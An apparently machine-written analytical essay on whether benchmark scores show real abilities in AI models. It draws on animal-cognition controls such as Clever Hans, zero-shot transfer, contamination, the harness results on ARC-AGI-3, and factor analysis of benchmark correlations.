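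Scores can also be unstable over time. Flaim and Blaisdell note that song sparrows, unlike most of the birds tested, showed two factors, and suggest this may be because the sparrows' performance varied so much from year to year. If a sparrow's score this year doesn't predict its score next year, it is hard to say the score measures a lasting ability.

Even a stable factor might not be general intelligence. In most of these tasks an animal learns which cue leads to food, so a shared factor could reflect the speed of associative learning (linking a cue with an outcome). In an early study, children's ability to learn which picture was associated with a reward was unrelated to their IQ, though performance on harder association tasks is related to IQ. A simple task may therefore measure the general factor well in mice but poorly in people. Researchers met the same problem when they gave human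 tests to language models.

Claims about narrower abilities don't depend on a general factor. For example, a rat can have spatial memory whether or not rats that do well in mazes also do well on other tasks.

### Failing with an ability and succeeding without it

Animal researchers rely on a distinction between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, how the subject uses that capacity on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky in 1965. A subject can fail despite having the competence, perhaps because it's distracted. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on evaluating awareness in AI, points out that a subject can also succeed without the competence. That paper reports a definition from Harding and Sharadin (2024), under which a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would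 reliably succeed when it "tries". "Reliably" excludes lucky successes, and "appropriate conditions" allows for failures unrelated to the capability.

Animals can fail tests of abilities they have, as dogs did with object permanence, the ability to keep track of objects that are out of sight. In a standard test, an experimenter puts a treat in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the treat there and shows the dog the empty container. A dog that understood what had happened would look behind the screen. Dogs often didn't, so early researchers concluded that they lacked object permanence. Voudouris and colleagues describe later work that found the container was distracting the dogs, which tracked it instead of the treat. Several independent measures now suggest that dogs do have object permanence.

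The horse Clever Hans is the classic example of an animal passing a test without the ability being tested. He became famous in Germany in the early 1900s for answering arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines*, the written version of her keynote at the AI conference NeurIPS in 2025, describes how observers suspected his trainer of cheating. But Hans could answer when the trainer was away, and an official study in 1904 judged his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions more carefully. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. He had been reading people's faces to tell when to stop tapping. Sending the trainer away hadn't revealed this because anyone else who knew the answer gave Hans the same cues without meaning to.

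In both cases the researchers corrected the mistake by changing the test, without assuming in advance how clever dogs or horses are. The same approach works on language models. Their poor results at adding large numbers don't necessarily show that they can't do arithmetic. Voudouris and colleagues explain that a model reads text in chunks called tokens, and that common numbers such as 100 are single tokens while long numbers are split awkwardly. When researchers reduce this problem, performance improves greatly. Scores can also overstate an ability. Some image classifiers beat people on ordinary photographs but fail after changes too small for a person to see, which suggests that they rely on cues people don't use.

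In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) warn against two ways of underrating language models: overlooking obstacles such as tokenization, and "mechanistic chauvinism", or refusing to count a strategy as competent because it differs from the human one. These are fair warnings, but the distinction between competence and performance could also be used to excuse any failure. A defender who says that a model failed only because of the format should have to predict that it will succeed when the format changes. The researchers who defended dogs and those who blamed tokenization both made such predictions.

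### Animal tests for AI systems

Beyret and colleagues built a simulated arena with walls, ramps, transparent tubes and balls that stand for food. The AI agent is a sphere that can roll and turn, and sees through a single camera. They planned 300 tests based on animal experiments and kept them secret until the end of a competition, in which one agent had to attempt them all. AI researchers often retrain the same algorithm separately for each task instead. Beyret and colleagues also classified the tests by the ability each one targets, whereas most AI challenges only specify a task.

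Beyret and colleagues couldn't copy animal experiments exactly, because an AI agent doesn't start with an animal's basic skills. A rat that fails a maze can at least walk around obstacles, but an untrained agent may not be able to. The researchers therefore provided a playground where agents could learn to move and push things before the tests. They kept the tests secret but put no other limits on what people could train their agents on, so two agents with the same score could have had very different preparation. In animal research, practice on similar mazes would spoil the experiment.

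*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) tests language models on nine standard rodent experiments, converted into maps made of text characters. A model sees the map, chooses moves such as going forward or turning, and receives rewards. The prompt is the same for every experiment and never states the goal, so the model has to discover it, as a mouse would. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the best of the smaller open models, 38.0% for random moves, and about 78.9% for rodents, by Bugaud's estimate. On a radial-arm maze with food in four of its eight arms, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 100% and no open model scored above 10%. But on an experiment where animals learn to move away when a signal warns of a shock, most of the leading commercial models scored only 10 to 40%, while one open model scored 95%.

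These results aren't good evidence that Claude Opus 4.7 is better than a mouse at anything in particular. Bugaud estimated the rodent figures from published learning curves and describes them as order-of-magnitude reference points. The scoring also favors the models. Each experiment came in three views, with 10 attempts per view for most of the commercial models, and only the best view counted. A model with a 50% chance of success on each attempt in every view would score about 63% on average. Bugaud says that using the standard view alone lowers overall scores by roughly 5 to 15 points, which would put Claude Opus 4.7 at 72 to 82%, possibly below the rodents.

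One experiment can be solved by following a cue, the kind of flaw Pfungst found in tests of the horse Clever Hans. In the Morris water maze, a mouse swims in a pool and gradually learns to find a platform hidden under the water by using landmarks around the pool. In the text version, a symbol on the map marks the hidden platform. A simple program that looks for visible goal symbols and plans a route to them solved this version every time, without any spatial learning. Descriptions of these famous experiments may also be in the models' training data, and the models are told in the prompt that they are in a behavioural experiment.

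The study's most useful findings are about interfaces. Bugaud changed settings such as how many past moves a small model could see and how many moves it had to choose at once. The model's score varied from 20% to 57%, though each figure came from few attempts. Bugaud concludes that the benchmark measures a model together with its interface, not the model alone. A dog researcher would say much the same about dogs and the containers used to test them, and would then repeat the test with other equipment to see which result holds up.

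### Right answers from the wrong rules

Mitchell thinks AI researchers should copy the methods of people who study animals and babies. She recommends that they watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in the subject, run control experiments to test rival explanations, vary the test items, investigate how the subject gets its answers, separate performance from competence, and study failures, including experiments that don't confirm their hypotheses. She considers control experiments perhaps the most important of these six principles, and says AI researchers largely ignore it.

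Her own group tried this on ConceptARC, a set of puzzles that each focus on a basic concept such as inside and outside. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Such benchmarks normally mark only the final grid. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2026) also asked people and three reasoning models to state the rule. When the models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people.

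Checking whether answers rest on the intended rule makes a substantial difference to the scores. If a model and a group of people each got 80% of the grids right, the model would have used the intended rule for about 56% of its answers and the people for about 72% of theirs. In one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, OpenAI's o3 stated a rule that didn't fit the examples but happened to give the right grid. When the models were given the puzzles as pictures, they sometimes stated the intended rule but drew the wrong grid because they had misjudged its size, so marking only the grid underrated them.

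A stated rule might not be how the model reached its answer. Mitchell reports that the rules almost always described the grids the models produced, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. A better objection to counting every unintended rule against a model comes from the text version, where numbers stand for colours. In the same puzzle, Google's Gemini gave a rule about the numbers that fit all the examples, though the grid it produced was wrong. People can't see such patterns because they see colours, but the model received numbers. Dismissing any such rule as not real reasoning seems close to mechanistic chauvinism. Beger and colleagues' narrower claim is easier to defend: accuracy can overstate *humanlike* abstract reasoning, which is what the puzzles are meant to test.

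Controls of this sort take time. Mitchell describes a 2007 study in which babies watched a shape try to climb a hill while another shape either helped or hindered it. The babies then preferred to reach for the helper. In 2012 another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top only when it had been helped, and found that babies seemed to prefer whichever scene had bouncing. The original team disputed this in 2015. In 2024, a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. The replication came 17 years after the original study, whereas AI developers replace their models within months. However, a control experiment on a language model can take only days, and a researcher can repeat it on the next model.

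### Which benchmarks does the precedent support?

This precedent gives little support for treating a typical benchmark score as a measure of general ability. Researchers accepted that dogs have object permanence because they found out why dogs failed, removed the cause, and got the same answer from several different tests, not because of one success rate on one task. The 85% on 200 mathematics problems is like Hans's success rate before Pfungst's experiments. It may well reflect a real ability, but nobody has run experiments that could show otherwise.

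A controlled version of the mathematics benchmark would present the same problems in several formats and with different numbers. To detect models that recite answers, it would include problems that look like well-known ones but have different answers. Some problems would omit a necessary fact, so a model that still gave the published answer must have gotten it from elsewhere. The benchmark would also have to pass Bowman and Dahl's carry-over test. Haznitrama and colleagues did some of this with the text and picture versions of their clinical tests.

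A critic can accept all this and still reject the analogy because animals are our relatives and language models are not. Banerjee and colleagues rely on this relationship when they take a general factor in tamarins to suggest that human cognition evolved from ancient neural structures that we share with other primates. If a chimpanzee and a child solve a problem in the same way, their shared ancestry is a reason to think that they use similar processes.

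Researchers attribute abilities to animals whose brains are very different from ours. Flaim and Blaisdell compare pigeons with people partly because a region of the pigeon brain seems to serve the same function as the prefrontal cortex, even though the ancestors of birds and mammals separated more than 300 million years ago. But birds and people share neurons, bodies and a need to find food. Some of the experimental reasoning does not depend on shared ancestry. For example, Pfungst's finding that Hans depended on seeing a face would be just as convincing if Hans had been a machine.

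Ancestry matters most when researchers decide which rival explanations to take seriously. Dogs can't read about object permanence, so researchers don't have to check whether a dog that finds a hidden treat learned the answer from a description of the test. A language model is trained on a vast amount of human text, including descriptions of many of these tests. We should expect it to give humanlike answers whether or not it reaches them as people do, so the resemblance is weaker evidence of a shared process than it would be in a chimpanzee. Researchers therefore need more controls for a model than for an animal.

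How much of the objection remains depends on what an ability claim means. On Borsboom's account, a real attribute causes the scores, so evidence of the underlying process matters a great deal, and a model's lack of ancestry removes one source of that evidence. On Cronbach and Meehl's account, the claim is about how results on different tests fit together, which researchers can check without knowing anything about the model's origins. If a model passed several well-controlled maze tests in different formats, that would support saying that it keeps track of where it has been, but not that it does so the way a rat does.

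## Is success without task-specific training evidence of a transferable ability?

Until about 2019, most language benchmarks came in two parts. Researchers trained a system on thousands of solved items and then tested it on the rest. A system that did well might have learned nothing except that benchmark, including any accidental patterns that gave answers away. A general-purpose model that does well without any of the solved items seems to be in a better position, because it must be drawing on something it learned elsewhere. The argument for a transferable ability goes like this:

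1. The model had no training for this task.
2. It did much better than chance.
3. So it used something that it had learned from other material.
4. Whatever carried over to this task will probably carry over to others.

The third claim follows if the first two are true. The fourth is an ordinary inductive guess, which is more plausible if the model succeeds on many unrelated tasks. The first claim is the hardest to establish, because training data drawn from much of the internet may include examples of almost any task.

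### Zero-shot and few-shot tests

In a zero-shot test, the model gets instructions but no solved examples. Here is a zero-shot prompt for judging restaurant reviews:

```
Is this review positive or negative?
Review: The soup was cold and nobody apologized.
Answer:
```

A few-shot prompt puts some solved examples before the question, such as the review "We're going back on Friday" with the answer "positive". The examples show the model what kind of answer the tester wants. They don't change its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so nothing it picks up from them carries over to the next prompt.

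### From GPT-2 to instruction tuning

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained to predict the next word in 8 million web pages, and tested it on tasks it had not been specially trained for. On questions about short passages, GPT-2 scored 55 on a 100-point measure of overlap with the right answers. It matched or beat three of four baseline systems without using any of the more than 127,000 training questions. To get a summary, the researchers added "TL;DR:" after an article. The summaries were barely better than three random sentences from the article, but they got worse without the "TL;DR:", which suggests that the model had connected the phrase with summarizing.

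Radford and colleagues thought the web pages in the training data were full of natural demonstrations of these tasks, such as an English sentence followed by its French translation, and that a model would have to learn the tasks to predict the text. So "zero-shot" originally meant that nobody had deliberately trained the model on the task, though its training data could include examples of it.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported that GPT-3 answered 64.3% of a set of trivia questions with no examples in the prompt and 71.2% with examples. The second figure matched the best systems that had been trained for the test and, like GPT-3, couldn't look anything up. Trivia is mostly recall, however, so GPT-3's arithmetic is better evidence of a transferable ability. It got about 80% of three-digit additions right when the prompt included examples. A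 search of the training data for 2,000 of the addition problems found only 17, so the model can't have memorized most of the answers. Many of its mistakes came from failing to carry a one, as a child's might. But it got less than 10% of five-digit additions right, so any ability to add was limited.

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford, Kim and colleagues extended the argument to vision, proposing that zero-shot transfer measures how well a model has learned to perform tasks. They tested CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images, which classifies a photograph by picking the closest match among captions such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP got 76.2% on ImageNet without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training photographs, about the same as a standard classifier trained on all of them.

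The researchers qualified this claim. They thought that on many image datasets, zero-shot accuracy tests whether a model can handle a new kind of picture more than whether it has learned a new task. CLIP also classified only 88% of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly, worse than a very simple classifier trained on the raw pixels, and almost nothing in its training images looked like those digits. They concluded that CLIP avoids the problem of generalization by training on images so varied that few new ones are unfamiliar, and that MNIST shows how easily this can fail.

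Two studies in 2021 controlled the training more strictly. Both used instruction tuning, which means training a pretrained language model further on many tasks written as instructions, but held out whole groups of tasks for testing. For FLAN, Wei, Bosma and colleagues sorted 62 datasets into 12 groups. Before testing the model on whether one sentence follows from another, for example, they trained it on no datasets of that type. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* reports that FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, by Sanh, Webson and colleagues, describes T0, a model about a sixteenth the size of GPT-3. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from held-out groups.

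This is strong evidence that practice on some tasks can improve performance on others, but it depends on a judgment about which tasks count as different. When Wei and colleagues tested sentence inference, they also removed tasks about recognizing paraphrases from the instruction tuning data, because the two are so similar. They didn't control the web text used for pretraining, which could have contained examples of the held-out tasks. Instruction tuning also made FLAN models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at the held-out tasks.

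Developers now usually pretrain a model on a huge collection of text, then train it on instructions and on people's judgments of its answers. Many add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. This is easiest in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. A company that sells a general assistant has no commercial reason to keep a group of tasks out of training, so FLAN's design has no obvious counterpart in the models people use today.

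### Was the task in the training data all along?

Contamination is the simplest way for the first claim to be false. OpenAI tried to remove text that overlapped with its benchmarks from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining would have been too expensive. It checked the effect and concluded that it was negligible for most benchmarks. Outsiders can rarely check this because they don't have the training data.

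A model could also do well because it has met the same kind of thing very often. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as particular animals or objects, appeared in the training data of CLIP-style models and image generators. Zero-shot performance on a concept rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of its frequency:

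accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(frequency)

If b, the gain in accuracy from each tenfold increase in training appearances, is 10 percentage points, a model that recognizes 40% of the pictures of something that appeared 1,000 times would need 10,000 appearances to reach 50% and 100,000 to reach 60%. The pattern held when the researchers removed training images that closely resembled the test images, so memorized pictures don't explain it.

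This result counts against saying that CLIP can classify anything one can name, but it is consistent with a narrower ability to recognize familiar things in new pictures. People also recognize common birds more reliably than rare ones. The result's implications for language models are less clear, because adding two numbers doesn't depend on having seen those numbers in the way that recognizing a bird depends on having seen that species.

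Items can also contain cues to their answers, as Clever Hans's questioners did. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, looked for such cues in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks covering subjects such as law, spatial reasoning and moral judgment. They trained a simple classifier on features such as which words and pairs of words appear in a question, and then had it predict the answers to other questions from the same benchmark. It could not reason about anything. They scored it by Cohen's κ, which compares the observed accuracy Pₒ with the accuracy Pₑ expected from guessing:

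κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

With two equally likely answers, 60% accuracy gives a κ of 0.2 and 80% gives 0.6. The classifier exceeded 0.2 on nine of the benchmarks and consistently exceeded 0.6 on a few, including one about corporate lobbying.

The classifier was trained on solved questions from each benchmark, unlike a model in a true zero-shot test. It could have learned that a certain word goes with "yes" in one benchmark, but a language model would have to learn this from contamination, from training on similar questions, or from a pattern common to ordinary text. So finding a cue doesn't show that language models use it. Pacchiardi and colleagues compared 44 language models' scores on the questions the classifier got right and those it got wrong. Models from OpenAI and Meta did slightly better on the first group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (adjusted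 p = 0.059). The researchers call their evidence inconclusive and note that the questions with cues may just have been easier.

### New items and altered items

Critics and defenders can test many of these explanations without seeing the training data. The most direct method is to write new items that match the old ones. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that Bean and colleagues judged generally valid. People wrote about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. The researchers matched these to the originals on features such as the number of steps and how often people solved them.

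A model that had memorized GSM8K should do much worse on GSM1k. The published version of the study found drops of up to about 8 percentage points, and some model families scored lower on GSM1k at nearly every size. The leading models of the time dropped little. With about 1,200 problems in one set, about 1,300 in the other and accuracy near 80%, chance alone produces gaps of up to about three points, so the small drops may not reflect a real difference. Some contamination occurred, but it didn't explain most of the models' success on these problems. GSM1k can't detect practice on other problems of the same type, though, because that would raise scores on both sets.

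Altering a problem tests whether a model follows its logic or relies on its resemblance to familiar problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned GSM8K problems into templates and changed the names and numbers. Every model they tested did worse when only the numbers changed. Scores fell by up to 65% when they added a relevant-sounding remark that did not affect the answer, such as a comment on the size of fruit to be counted. This suggests that the models of 2024 often relied on how such problems usually look. But new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, and the remark might also mislead a person who has learned that every detail in a school problem matters.

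Another approach is to train every model on the same task material before testing it. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) did this with older and newer models in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Much of the newer models' advantage on GSM8K and MMLU disappeared, so part of it had apparently come from more practice with tasks of that kind. The method requires permission to train the model, which companies seldom give for their best ones.

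### ARC-AGI-3 and the search for unfamiliar tasks

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are designed to avoid the problem by using tasks unlike anything in the training data. They are based on Chollet's view that intelligence is efficiency at acquiring new skills. The first two versions consisted of coloured-grid puzzles, and the organisers kept the test puzzles private.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how developers can defeat a private test if the public puzzles are of the same kind. They can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions automatically, then train it on the successful reasoning. The foundation believes something like this happened with the first two versions of ARC-AGI, whether or not anyone intended it. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 correctly named the colours that the numbers stood for, although the prompt didn't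 mention ARC or give the colour code. This is good evidence that ARC puzzles were in the training data, but it doesn't show how much they raised the score.

The third version, released in March 2026, uses 135 small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the goal, the rules and the effect of each action. Designers kept out words, numbers and recognizable symbols. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. Only 25 games are public. The foundation made the 110 private ones harder and unlike the public ones, so that practising on the public games would be less useful. ARC Prize reports that one entrant in its 2026 competition had trouble because results on the public games didn't reliably predict results on the hidden ones.

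The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the model took, the level's score is

min(1.15, h/a)²

A model that takes 20 actions on a level where the baseline is 10 scores 25% for that level, and one that takes 50 scores 4%. A model can therefore finish a level and still score low because it took many more actions than the baseline. Later levels count for more. "Solvable by humans" means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

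When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* later reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The foundation took the early results as a sign that AI reasoning still depended on working in fields where a model has plenty of knowledge and developers can check answers automatically. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra did far better. If its training included nothing much like these games, the foundation's view was wrong, or at least became outdated within six months.

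### Does the ability belong to the model or to the model with its software?

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, on the same 55 private games. A harness is the software that passes a model each observation from a task and sends back the model's action. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses features that the model's developer built for long tasks. For Astra, these features keep its hidden reasoning from one action to the next and summarize the history when it gets too long. OpenAI calls this summarizing "compaction."

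OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. The harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work the game out again each time, and it dropped the oldest part of the history as it grew. With both settings changed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

| Model | Official or Standard harness | Reasoning kept, history summarized |
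|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The public games are easier, so the rows understate the difference between the two models. Astra did better than Sol under both conditions, and both models did much better with their memory intact, so the results depend on both the model and the software. News reports often compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's official 7.8%, which mixes the two conditions. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own launch coverage made that comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

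TNW's headline goes too far, though a striking result supports it. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than it scored on the Standard harness at maximum effort. Sol, however, had similar software and scored only 38.3% on easier games. Good software seems to let a capable model use its abilities, but it can't make just any model capable.

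Sometimes the skill comes from the harness rather than the model. The foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 using three public games, then tested them on the others. Results were very good on some games and terrible on others. A harness built at Duke raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another the model scored 0.0% with or without it. If people put their own solution strategies into a harness, they deserve most of the credit for its success. To show how far this can go, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying what human players did.

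The Provider Adapter's two settings are the same ones OpenAI uses in ChatGPT and its coding product, so they contain no advice about grid games. Taking away a model's reasoning after every move is like testing a person who forgets their thoughts each time they press a button. Harding and Sharadin define a capability as something that shows itself in appropriate conditions, and the adapter seems the more appropriate condition for claims about what Astra can do. The Standard harness is still useful for comparing companies' models, and ARC Prize now reports both. ARC Prize thinks a future general AI should be able to solve the games with only what the Standard harness provides, but that is a demanding requirement for saying that a system can learn new games, since people who rely on notes or a calendar can still be good planners.

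An ability claim should therefore name the system it is about. The claim that Astra can work out unfamiliar games with compaction and retained reasoning is well supported. Saying only that Astra can work them out omits those features, which made a difference of 37 points between its best scores on the two harnesses and about 80 points at low reasoning effort. The fuller claim covers other uses with the same software, but a firm whose harness drops Astra's reasoning shouldn't expect the same performance. ARC Prize also tried a third harness in which Astra could write and run code, and the model built small software libraries for particular games. The human testers had no such tools, so that setup tests something different.

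### When developers know the benchmark

In March, ARC Prize published 25 games, the scoring rule and the testing prompt, which showed every developer what to prepare for. The foundation distinguishes two forms of overfitting. A system can be tuned to the public games, which testing on private games deals with, or it can be trained on thousands of artificial games in the same style. The foundation says it will discount scores that come from such targeting "to the extent possible". It can choose the harness but can't inspect the training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment work for the model's performance, which doesn't settle whether the training included games like these.

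Some evidence suggests that Astra wasn't merely repeating learned solutions. On the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It also invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, how they interacted and what to do next. A model can't have memorised the rules of a private game, so it must have worked them out. But a model that had practised on many artificial grid games would also get good at this, and its notes might look much the same. Success on private games can therefore show that a model has learned a skill rather than particular solutions, but it can't easily show whether that skill is limited to grid games or is a general ability to learn new things.

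ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, and points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. We have to look at other tasks to see how far the skill extends. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (November 2026) reported that OpenAI's next model had reached 100%, which ARC Prize confirmed. The new model scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's index of coding tasks, the same as GPT-6 Astra, and users complained that it repeated steps in long tasks and stopped to ask odd questions. TecStudio doesn't say which harness the model used on ARC-AGI-3. If it was the Standard harness, the model gained 37 points, and its unchanged coding score would be good evidence against transfer. If it was the Provider Adapter, the model gained a tenth of a point, too little to expect any effect on its coding.

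When the training data are secret, nobody outside the company can verify that a model had no training for a task, so the argument's first claim has to be weakened. It could instead say that the benchmark didn't exist when the model's training ended. That is easy to check, and it makes a benchmark's first results the least likely to be inflated by practice. The scores below 1% in March 2026 couldn't have been inflated by practice on ARC-AGI-3, though the harness probably lowered them. Astra's results came six months later, so practice can't be ruled out. They are strong evidence that Astra can work out new games of this kind, but weaker evidence about how it would handle an unfamiliar kind of problem.

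Developers could supply the missing evidence. Wei and colleagues did this in 2021 by choosing in advance which groups of tasks to leave out of instruction tuning. A company could leave one type of task out of a model's reinforcement learning, name it publicly, and let an outside evaluator confirm the omission and run the test. The company would have to accept that the model might be slightly worse at that task, at least until the test was over.

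## Do benchmark scores reflect one underlying dimension?

Success on one benchmark, such as GPT-6 Astra's on ARC-AGI-3, can't show how far a skill extends. Scores from many models on many benchmarks provide a different kind of evidence. The argument from structure goes like this:

1. Benchmarks on different subjects, such as mathematics and programming, put models in nearly the same order.
2. If these benchmarks had nothing in common, their rankings would agree only by luck.
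3. So a score on any one of them carries information about something common to all of them.

This conclusion leaves open whether the common factor is an ability, since larger or newer models might simply do better on everything. It also leaves open whether one common factor is enough to describe how models differ. The answer to that depends on how researchers determine the number of dimensions from a table of scores.

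### Three benchmarks and one component

Suppose a researcher scores many models on benchmarks of mathematics, programming and reading, and rescales each set of scores to have a variance of 1. The total variance is then 3. Every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.7:

```
              maths   programming   reading
maths          1.0        0.7         0.7
programming    0.7        1.0         0.7
reading        0.7        0.7         1.0
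```

Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model, where the squares of the weights must add up to 1. The three benchmarks are interchangeable here, so the best weights are equal, at 1/√3 each. The variance of this sum, called its eigenvalue, is the sum of all nine numbers in the table divided by 3:

(3 × 1 + 6 × 0.7) / 3 = 2.4

The first principal component therefore covers 2.4/3, or 80%, of the variance. The other two each have an eigenvalue of 0.3 and cover 10%. If the benchmarks were unrelated, each component would cover 33%, so the baseline for the 80% is 33%, not zero.

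With n benchmarks and an average correlation of r, the first component explains at least (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of the variance. Readers can therefore estimate the first component's minimum share even when a study reports only the average correlation.

Factor analysis models only the correlations between benchmarks, whereas principal components summarize all the variance, including variance peculiar to one benchmark, such as the effect of its odd wording. Spearman applied the same factor model to mental tests. In this example, the product of any two loadings must be 0.7, so each loading is √0.7, or about 0.84. The factor accounts for 70% of each benchmark's variance, and the other 30% is specific to that benchmark.

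So the same table of scores yields a component that accounts for 80% of the variance, a factor that accounts for 70% of it, and a factor that accounts for 100% of the shared variance. All three figures are correct, and studies differ in which one they report.

### How the choice of tests and models changes the answer

Now suppose the researcher adds three benchmarks on understanding pictures. They correlate at 0.7 with one another but at only 0.1 with the three text benchmarks. The first component now covers 45% of the variance and the second covers 35%. One dimension no longer describes the data well, even though the models and their scores on the text benchmarks haven't changed.

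The 45% component has positive weights on all six benchmarks, so it looks like general ability. The 35% component has positive weights on text and negative weights on pictures, so it separates models that are relatively good at text from models that are relatively good at pictures. But the researcher can rotate the two components, which means replacing them with two new mixtures that fit the data equally well. After a suitable rotation, each mixture covers 40% of the variance, and one depends almost entirely on the text benchmarks while the other depends almost entirely on the picture benchmarks. The researcher can therefore describe the same scores as general ability plus a leaning towards text or pictures, or as two nearly separate abilities, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either description.

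The choice of models matters as much. Suppose each text score is the sum of a model's general level, with a variance of 7, and something specific to the benchmark, with a variance of 3. The correlation between two benchmarks is then 7/10. If the researcher keeps only models of similar general level, so that the variance of that level falls to 1, the correlation falls to 1/4 and the first component covers only 50% of the variance. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) found that a few "principal capabilities" could describe the scores of 77 models, but it cautions that this type of analysis depends heavily on which models and benchmarks the researcher chooses.

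Both methods are also limited to detecting differences between models. If every model in the sample wrote perfect grammar, grammar scores would not vary, so no factor would represent grammatical ability even though every model had it.

### How closely do benchmarks agree?

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the models, between pairs of benchmarks on its website. (It gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another.) The median correlation was 0.73. Epoch AI also sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

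If scores roughly follow a bell curve, these figures imply that when one model beats another on a mathematics benchmark, it will also beat it on a second mathematics benchmark about 80% of the time, and on a coding benchmark about 75% of the time. For unrelated benchmarks, the rate would be 50%. A shared subject therefore adds only about five percentage points.

This supports the claim that scores reflect something general, but it undercuts the claim that a particular benchmark measures mathematical reasoning. The narrower claim needs discriminant validity, and a gap of 0.11 is little evidence of it. The gap might be larger with better categories, since the benchmarks in "other" presumably count as belonging together even though they may have little in common.

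Epoch AI's correlations include pairs of benchmarks with as few as five models in common. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would reach a correlation of 0.7 about 12% of the time. Luck can't explain a median of 0.73 over about a hundred pairs, but the wide range of models can explain part of it. One of the benchmarks, METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any test would put models that far apart in the same order. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks covering only recent models might correlate less.

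Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where people share models, and removed near-duplicates until 591 remained. All the correlations among their 12 tests were positive, with an average of 0.73. Correlations among mental tests in people usually average 0.45 to 0.50. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance in the models' scores, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

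Ilić and Gignac discuss reasons why the models' average correlation of 0.73 between tests might be too high. Half of the tests had hundreds or thousands of questions, so their scores contained little random error that could hide the correlations. Among the six shortest tests, the average fell to 0.63, which is still above the human figure. Ilić and Gignac also acknowledge that none of the tests involved spatial reasoning. In people, verbal tests correlate more closely than mental tests in general, at about 0.55 to 0.60, but that is still below the models' average.

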